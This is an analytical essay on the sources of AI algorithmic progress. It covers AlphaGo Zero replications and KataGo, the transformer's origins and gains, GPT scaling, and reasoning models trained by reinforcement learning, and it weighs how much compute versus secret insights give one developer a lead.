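Facebook released its own version, ELF OpenGo, in May 2018, less than seven months after DeepMind's paper. It won all 20 of its games against top professionals, and *ELF OpenGo* (2019) calls it "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that the Chinese company Tencent won a 2018 AI competition with another version, PhoenixGo. Volunteers donated computing time to train a third, Leela Zero. These teams showed that others could reach superhuman strength, but none could test its program directly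 against AlphaGo Zero, so their results don't establish exactly when they matched DeepMind.

Computing power was a bigger obstacle than expertise. AlphaGo Zero needed four TPUs to play a match, but far more computation to train. During training, it took about 0.4 seconds per move. If games averaged 200 moves, one machine would have needed about 12 years to play its 4.9 million training games. DeepMind finished in three days, which implies about 1,500 machines. Facebook used 2,000 GPUs.

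The method spread to other games. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, reached a similar standard in chess and shogi, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists an independent program that also learned Othello and Gomoku. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes software that applies similar methods to Hex and Havannah. All these games have exact rules, a clear result and no hidden information, so a program can simulate them perfectly. The method is much more general than a program built only for Go, but its success in these games doesn't show that it would work for running a company or treating a patient.

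Replicating AlphaGo Zero soon took much less computation. Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a program he built at Jane Street. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 GPUs, using roughly 50 times less computation than ELF OpenGo had.

Wu ran ablations on six changes and found that each made training between 1.25 and 1.65 times faster. One was to search deeply on only a quarter of turns and quickly on the rest, so that the program finished more games. Another was to predict who would control each point on the board as well as who would win. The extra prediction shows which part of the board the program misjudged, which the result of the game alone does not.

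The six factors multiply to about 9. Wu thinks this underestimates their combined effect, because several changes were still becoming more useful when his two-day tests ended, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. This second stage of progress looks much more like Hanson's picture than the first. It also reintroduced some human knowledge of Go. Predicting control of the board and the final score made training 1.65 times faster, and a set of hand-designed features and small Go-specific rules made it 1.55 times faster. Together these two changes account for over 40 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Wu concluded that AlphaZero could succeed without such features but was "far from obsoleting them".

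## The transformer

Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the algorithmic progress in their reconstruction to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. Like AlexNet, it combined a new design with several older ideas and soon spread beyond its inventors.

### Comparing every word with every other

Before 2017, most language networks, including LSTMs, were recurrent. A recurrent network updates its running summary, h, after each word it reads:

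hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t. The network can't calculate its summary after word 500 until it has calculated the 499 earlier summaries, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once sits partly idle. Information from an early word also has to survive every step between that word and a later one.

*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to read every word between "bank" and "river" before it can tell which kind of bank this is. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare the two words in a single step.

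For each word, a layer of the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys measure how relevant one word is to another, and values hold the information that passes between them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each query. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a score for every pair of words. Dividing by √d stops longer queries and keys from producing larger scores, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If "bank" scores 3 with "river", 1 with "crossing" and 0 with "arrived", and we ignore the other words, the weights are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The layer averages the three words' values using these weights, so "river" has the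 most influence on the new representation of "bank".

Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, eight in the basic model, so it can pick up different relationships between words. A small ordinary neural network then processes each word separately. Attention ignores word order, so the transformer also adds information about each word's position.

During training, the network can predict every word of a translation at once, because the correct translation is already available and the program hides the later words from each prediction. When the network translates a new sentence, it still has to produce one word at a time.

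The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. By the formulas in the paper, an attention layer that represents each word with 512 numbers needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word document.

### One insight or the last of several

Attention predated the transformer by three years. Earlier translation networks had compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this held the networks back, so in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) they let the network search the source sentence for relevant parts as it produced each word. But until the transformer, they and most others who used attention added it to a recurrent network.

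Uszkoreit and three colleagues had already tried attention without recurrence on a smaller problem, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The basic version of their network, in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), did not use word order.

Other parts came from outside language research. Residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train by adding a layer's input to its output, came from image recognition. AlphaGo Zero also used them. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalisation in 2016, and the Adam optimiser, the forerunner of AdamW, dates from 2014. Vaswani and colleagues also used dropout, as AlexNet had.

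The transformer's central new idea was to remove recurrence and rely on attention for the whole task. Uszkoreit later recalled that an early version only matched LSTMs. Noam Shazeer then heard about the project by chance, joined it and rewrote the code, and the results improved greatly. He also proposed the scaled form of attention, the parallel attention calculations and the position signal. Aidan Gomez, an intern on the team, said the final design came from very fast trial and error, in which they kept adding and removing parts.

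The paper reports some of those experiments. Using one attention calculation per layer instead of eight lowered translation quality by 0.9 points on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a program's translations match human ones. Removing dropout lowered it by 1.2 points. Changing the kind of position signal made almost no difference. So dropout, an older technique, contributed more to the basic model than using eight attention calculations, which was new, although none of these tests measured the value of removing recurrence.

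People still disagree about whether the transformer was a large insight or a small improvement. In an online argument about whether AI designs change gradually, one participant cited it as an obvious break with earlier networks. Others replied that it was at most one step beyond the LSTM, since attention and residual connections already existed. One of them thought a better example of sudden change was neural translation, which arrived in 2014 and quickly beat complicated hand-designed systems.

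### The gain in 2017

The original paper compares the transformer with earlier translation programs. These are its results for English to German:

| Program | BLEU score | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (ConvS2S) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Mixture-of-experts model, the best single rival | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined, the best rival overall | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
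| Transformer, basic | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The basic transformer trained in 12 hours on eight chips and beat the best rival by about one point, with 23 times less training compute. The large one trained for three and a half days on the same number of chips and beat that rival by two points.

The results for English to French were less clear. The basic transformer scored 38.1, below every rival in the comparison. The large one scored 41.8 according to the abstract and 41.0 according to the text. Both figures beat the best earlier single model, which scored 40.56, and the large transformer used about a fifth of that model's compute. Only the higher figure beats the best earlier combination of networks, which scored 41.29.

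The transformer's two-point improvement was impressive but not unusual. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) had reported a gain of 5.0 points on translation between English and German from adding attention to a recurrent network. Later points may be harder to gain, but judging by translation quality alone, adding attention looks at least as important as removing everything except attention.

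The saving in compute was a better sign of what followed. Gundlach and colleagues find that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, so experiments of this size would have shown only a small part of it. One participant in the online argument pointed out that a graph of language models' prediction error over time has no jump when transformers arrive, though its slope may change. He thought transformers mainly let developers make better use of the compute they were about to buy.

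### Google published it and OpenAI built on it

Google released code with the paper, and in August 2017 Uszkoreit invited readers to train their own transformers with a few commands. At OpenAI, Sutskever suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on the idea. OpenAI announced the first GPT model on 11 June 2018, a year after the transformer paper.

OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) described its approach as "a combination of two existing ideas", transformers and pre-training on unlabelled text. Earlier researchers had pre-trained LSTMs in much the same way, but Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues argued in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that LSTMs could use only a short stretch of text. They trained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, adjusted it for each of 12 language tasks, and beat the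 best earlier results on nine. They wrote that the model "largely follows the original transformer work".

In 2018 Google introduced BERT, a transformer language model it later applied to search, and began to use transformers in its translation service. But OpenAI moved faster with models that write text, releasing GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2024 all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google. Several had started AI companies, including Cohere and Character.AI, and one had joined OpenAI.

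In July 2020, two months after GPT-3 came out, the US patent office granted Google a patent on the transformer, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2020). Google had sought patents on the design to defend itself against claims by other companies, not to stop them from using it.

Google never tried to keep the transformer secret, so we can't know from this history whether it could have. But the history does show that a company may not know which of its ideas are worth keeping secret. Around the time the paper came out, Shazeer proposed that Google replace its whole search index with a giant transformer, and even Łukasz Kaiser, another of the inventors, thought this was ridiculous. Altman has said he doesn't think anyone at Google realised what the paper meant. Uszkoreit disagrees and thinks Google could have had something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020, but even that would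 have put it only about a year ahead of OpenAI.

Even if Google had kept the transformer secret, a rival might soon have developed it. Attention was already public, Google's earlier papers had described it without recurrence, and Facebook's ConvS2S had replaced recurrence with convolutions. A rival would have had to combine these ideas and then do the same trial and error, which took Google's team a few months once Shazeer had joined.

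### Hybrids

As of late 2026, the leading models still appear to be transformers, although outsiders can't be sure because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their full designs. Some developers have built hybrids, in which many layers carry forward a running summary, as a recurrent network does, or use a form of attention that needs less computation. The computation in those layers grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

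Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses such layers for three quarters of the network and ordinary attention for the rest. MiniMax, another Chinese company, released a hybrid in January 2025 but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. If hybrids take over, developers will have replaced attention a few layers at a time, a more gradual change than the one in 2017.

### What improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4

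The 2023 review that scored Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions treated GPT-4 as evidence for Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements, relying on an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman says OpenAI is good at "finding a lot of small wins and multiplying them together". He says getting from GPT-3 to GPT-4 involved "hundreds of complicated things", from how the company collects and cleans data to how it trains the model, though outsiders may think it did just one thing.

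A commenter under the review disagreed, arguing that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in having far more compute, along with the engineering needed to run the same kind of model on more chips. The commenter expected somebody to match GPT-4's performance and efficiency within two or three years with very simple code and at most two new insights, because the same had happened with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

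GPT-3's development supports the commenter's view. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes its design as the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers restrict attention mostly to nearby words, an idea from an earlier paper. But GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, so any difference in ability between them came from size, not a new idea. Still, training GPT-3 also required preparing the data. *Transformer models* (2023) lists a collection of 500 billion tokens, about four fifths of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

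The next improvement came from post-training rather than a larger model. GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, and *Transformer models* describes it as basically a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on people's examples and preferences.

The evidence about GPT-4 is mostly Altman's word, since OpenAI hasn't published the design. He knows what his company did, but he has a reason to make its work sound hard to copy. The two sides are partly talking about different models, and each may be right about the models it has in mind.

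If Altman is right about GPT-4, a rival who learns one of OpenAI's secrets gains little. But a single company could still build a lead from small improvements if it kept enough of them to itself. Fifty improvements the size of the average record in the nanoGPT speedrun would make training about nine times more efficient. This differs somewhat from Hanson's picture, in which the improvements are spread across a whole field.

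If the commenter is right, the lead goes to whoever buys the compute first, and any rival with enough money can follow. Neither account gives an advantage to a small team with a secret insight. The commenter's account does fit another part of Yudkowsky's view, that a simple design can learn a wide range of things. The reviewer thought these claims were easy to confuse. A few insights may be enough to explain how rockets work, even though real rockets are complicated.

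In the same interview, Altman said general AI would need important ideas that were still missing. He guessed that it would take a big new idea, though he could believe that some very small ones might be enough.

### Who foresaw the importance of compute

The reviewer compared the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 with what had happened since:

| Question | Whose prediction did better? |
|---|---|
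| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Would AI systems find it easy to share knowledge? | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI system help others? | Hanson |
| Would progress depend heavily on compute? | Hanson |
| Would AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Unclear |
| Would simple designs work across many subjects? | Unclear |
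| Would a few insights be enough? | Hanson, on one reading |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but that weighting the questions differently could make the two about equal or put Hanson far ahead. One reader would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse almost nothing from the old one. Another thought that if people still can't agree on who was right, the predictions may have been too vague to score.

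On compute, Hanson was right about the direction, but he wrote much less about it than Yudkowsky did. The review includes no prediction of anything like the growth that followed. The reviewer says the compute used to train AI models doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020.

One commenter defended Yudkowsky with a thought experiment. If someone had sent modern chips back to 2008, researchers might have gone on to invent the transformer. If they had instead received the transformer paper and a few others, they could have made quick progress with the hardware they had, and would have known what to build more of.

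A good graphics chip in 2008 could do at most about a trillion operations a second. By a rough calculation, one such chip with enough memory could have trained the basic translation transformer in about 38 days. Training GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have taken ten thousand such chips more than sixty years. A team that had the design in 2008 could have been years ahead in translation, but to build anything like GPT-4 it would have had to wait for better chips, which its rivals could have bought too.

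## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and that o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. OpenAI described the training only in outline. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in *DeepSeek-R1* and released a model that did about as well as o1.

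### How the training works

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model that had finished pre-training, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, each with reasoning followed by an answer. The program rewarded each correct answer and gave a small extra reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate, labelled parts.

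The next step compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. It repeats this for thousands of steps.

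DeepSeek trained this first model, R1-Zero, without showing it how to reason or telling it to write more. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second method were right more often, so training made them more common, and the typical response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent.

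R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so to make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 good examples of reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the base model again on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 79.2 for o1. DeepSeek later put the cost of this training at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million to train V3.

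### The case for a large advance

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute. Based on this curve, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Their estimates for other tests and for an early Anthropic reasoning model ranged from no gain to a hundredfold, with a central value near ten. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute.

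Ho's best guess for all software progress is also about tenfold a year, so this one change may have been worth an average year of software progress. Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly bigger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. But Gundlach and colleagues later extrapolated a 352-fold gain from transformers at 2023 scale, so which gain is bigger depends on how much compute a developer has.

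The tenfold figure also leaves out a running cost. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional mode in which it thinks for longer. Ho and Berg compared its scores with and without that mode and attributed roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the training and half to the extra thinking. The extra thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which adds to the cost of every question.

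The improvement was fairly broad. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the tests they examined, and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models barely improved at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that the training works best on questions whose answers are easy to check, and most tests consist of such questions.

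The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the gain in the context of other models. It combines more than 50 tests with the method of Ho and colleagues, which assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has a capability of 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

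The two largest rises in the record score came from OpenAI's first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's July 2026 table, the record stood at 130.0 before o1-preview scored 135.9 and o1-mini, a smaller model released the same day, scored 136.6. o1, released three months later, raised the record to 142.7. By June 2026, no other rise had been much larger than three points.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 make a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 133.0, although Epoch AI estimates that R1 used only about 6 per cent more total training compute. The true gain from reasoning training may be larger, because V3 had already learned from the outputs of an early version of R1. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, scored 137.6. Its training used about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4's and about 100 times as much as R1's.

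The record on the index rose by 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year, which would put o1 about 13 months ahead of the trend. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning training, o1 was more than a year and a half ahead. AI Impacts counted jumps in other technologies only if they were at least ten years ahead of the trend, and both estimates for o1 are far below that. Either would still be a long lead over a competitor.

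### Older ideas and stronger base models

Most of the method was already public. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked solutions before each question and let the model write out its own reasoning. This raised the score of the largest version of Google's PaLM on a set of school arithmetic problems from 18 to 57 per cent. In the same year, Zelikman and colleagues, in *STaR*, had a model write reasoning for many problems, trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. DeepSeek published its own update rule, including the comparison within groups, in February 2024, when the rule raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics only from 47 to 52 per cent.

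One explanation for the much larger gain a year later is that the base models had improved. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success in 16, compared with 81 per cent for a model that solves it once in ten. Steady progress in pre-training could therefore make an old method that was nearly useless very powerful within a generation or two of models.

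Experiments with small models support this explanation. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. On a number puzzle, Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. Qwen already tended to check its steps and go back when something failed. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

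So a team that had thought of the method in 2020 would probably have gained little from it. This makes reasoning training look like the final addition to earlier advances that took years to develop. But every leading developer had access to those advances in 2024, and OpenAI was the first to turn them into a product.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training gives a model new abilities. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

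For example, suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, while the trained model always solves 70 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5 per cent and the trained model 70 per cent. With 100 attempts, the base model's score rises to about 99 per cent, while the trained model's stays at 70. On this view, training makes the model much more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but somewhat reduces their variety.

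One reply is that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, especially if it gets hundreds of attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. The trained model then stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems at every number of attempts they tested. This result depends on the checking model having graded the reasoning correctly.

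Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it was given. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, especially in mathematics, so this kind of training may add more on tasks that pre-training covers poorly.

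The results can also depend on the model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that a Qwen mathematics model gained 21 points on a standard test when rewarded at random, compared with 29 points when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Other researchers later found signs that Qwen had seen many of the test problems before, so part of what looked like learning to reason was probably the model recalling what it had memorised.

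Even if reinforcement learning only brings out ability the base model already has, the practical gain can be very large, because users often can't recognise the one right answer among 100. But a developer would then need an excellent base model to benefit from the insight, so a small team without one would have much less to gain.

### Refinements after R1

Developers have changed nearly every part of the recipe since R1. Khatri and colleagues (2025) tested many of these changes in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the success rate on problems held back from training follows a curve of the form

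R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve levels off at A, unlike the scaling laws of pre-training, in which error keeps falling by the same fraction for each tenfold increase in compute.

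A change to the recipe can therefore help by lowering M or raising A. Halving M halves the compute needed, a compute-equivalent gain of two. Raising A lets the model reach success rates that the old recipe could not reach with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain at those rates is infinite.

Most of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested, including how to average the error and how to scale the advantages, mainly affected efficiency. A few raised the ceiling. One was to use 32-bit numbers for the calculations in the model's last layer, because the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them had been calculating slightly different probabilities. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a large effect from a change that is hard to call a deep insight.

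The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the early part of the run closely predicted the rest. Almost every component came from earlier work by other groups, so this stage resembles the nanoGPT speedrun, where many people's small improvements added up. But because the researchers compared recipes for an existing method, their study can't measure how much the method itself contributed.

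Developers also used much more compute for reasoning training. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, this compute grew about tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. It could not keep growing tenfold every few months, because it would soon match the compute used for the rest of training. Its growth would then have to slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year, and progress might slow too. Up to June 2026, the record on the capabilities index showed no such slowdown.

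### A lead of about four months

DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, and DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored higher than o1-preview on the capabilities index but three points lower than the full o1, which held the record for 98 days until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March. OpenAI's public lead therefore lasted three or four months, although the advance equalled more than a year of progress at the old pace. OpenAI may have had the method for much longer before it released anything.

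DeepSeek may have been helped by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. This can save a great deal of work. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

In the version of its paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained V3-Base on such outputs, but that the web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data ended in July 2024, before o1-preview came out. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users and showed them only summaries, so copying it would have been difficult. Outsiders cannot check the training data, but if DeepSeek's account is right, OpenAI's models may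 have helped make its base model stronger, though DeepSeek did not get its reasoning method by copying o1's answers.

Other teams soon reproduced the method on open models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style experiment on the same model with a tenth of the training steps. Distillation, which here meant training the model on R1's outputs, still worked better at that size. In DeepSeek's tests, it took the 32-billion-parameter model to 73 per cent on the AIME, while reinforcement learning alone took it to 47 per cent. Once one strong reasoning model was public, weaker developers could get much of the benefit without repeating its training.

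### Whether the trend bent

If reasoning training was a large advance, the general trend in AI capability might show it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the record score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview.

That date does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, because a fit with a single bend can put the bend too early. Suppose the record rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points, and then rose by 15 a year. If the later line is extended backwards, it is 3 points above the earlier line in September, and the gap shrinks by 7 points for each year further back. The lines meet three sevenths of a year before the jump, in April, although the trend did not change then.

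Models also made some progress before o1-preview. Epoch AI's index gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, 126.5. Three more records between April and June 2024 raised the top score to 130.0. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore reflect an unusually slow year after GPT-4, which was far ahead of its rivals. The index has too little data from before 2023 to show how unusual that year was.

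METR uses a separate measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected the model behind these estimates, which cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent. This hardly changes the trend. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. A 20 per cent cut at the end would remove only a third of one doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days.

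Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration in METR's data, 40 per cent, and dates it to October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview. The two estimates may differ partly because fitting a line to all the data since 2024 makes a jump within that period look like faster steady growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump when it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, then tested how well each curve predicted the next six months. For the capabilities index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score, two straight lines did best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data aren't enough to firmly distinguish a jump from a gradual speeding up.

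They also cannot separate the effect of reasoning training from the effects of other changes made around the same time. Developers began to use more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer. A steeper line could come from the original insight producing gains as developers scaled it, from refinements like those Khatri and colleagues tested, or from the additional compute.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests how well models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on this setting. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

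## Whether one team can keep the gain from an insight

Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within about four months. A team that found the next big insight might keep it secret for longer, but its gain would also depend on how much compute it had.

### Why an insight helps the largest developer most

Suppose a small lab invents a method that makes training ten times more efficient, while its largest rival has twenty times as much compute. Effective compute is a developer's compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The new method raises the lab's effective compute from a twentieth of its rival's to half, so the lab is still behind.

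If the rival copies the method and also gains a factor of ten, it has 200 units, and the lab is back to a twentieth of the rival's total. The lab ends up further behind than it started if the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's seems to. If the gain grows as C^0.25, for example, the rival's multiplier is 20^0.25, or about 2.1, times as large as the lab's. The rival then gains a factor of about 21 and has about 420 units, which leaves the lab 42 times behind, up from 20 before it had the idea.

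Insights are often complements to compute and data, in the economist's sense that having more of one makes the other more valuable. The Chinchilla paper's advice to train on more text, for example, is of little use to a developer that has no more good text. But some insights replace a scarce resource. A method that learned from as little data as a person does would most help the teams with the least data.

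Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. Their estimate of a 3,360-fold gain by 2023 applies only at the compute frontier. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, they think the gain could be only about 20-fold. By comparison, Moore's law alone would make hardware about 32 times more efficient in ten years.

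Compute also helps developers find insights. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones, so a lab with few chips may not know which of its ideas work at scale. A shortage of chips can push researchers towards efficient methods, and Ho credits DeepSeek with several. But he thinks most of the notable advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

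### Compute and company secrets in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from methods that only its developer has. They collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then fitted the formula

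ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, corrected for lucky guesses. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's average advantage, and the remainder is specific to one model. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the compute-equivalent gain. The latest models have a period term of 0.69, so shared progress was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

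The table compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It also compares an early model that scored above 15 per cent with the smallest later model that did so, counting only major developers.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best models | Smallest models above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
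| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Growth in compute accounts for more than all of the improvement at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold. Shared and private methods contributed about equally to that fall.

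Developers differed by up to 61 times in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as the average small developer, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Secret insights don't explain all of these differences, because Mertens and colleagues count learning from another company's model as part of a developer's own methods. Microsoft's small Phi models are a well-known example of training on text that other models wrote, and the comparison leaves out the compute that went into those other models.

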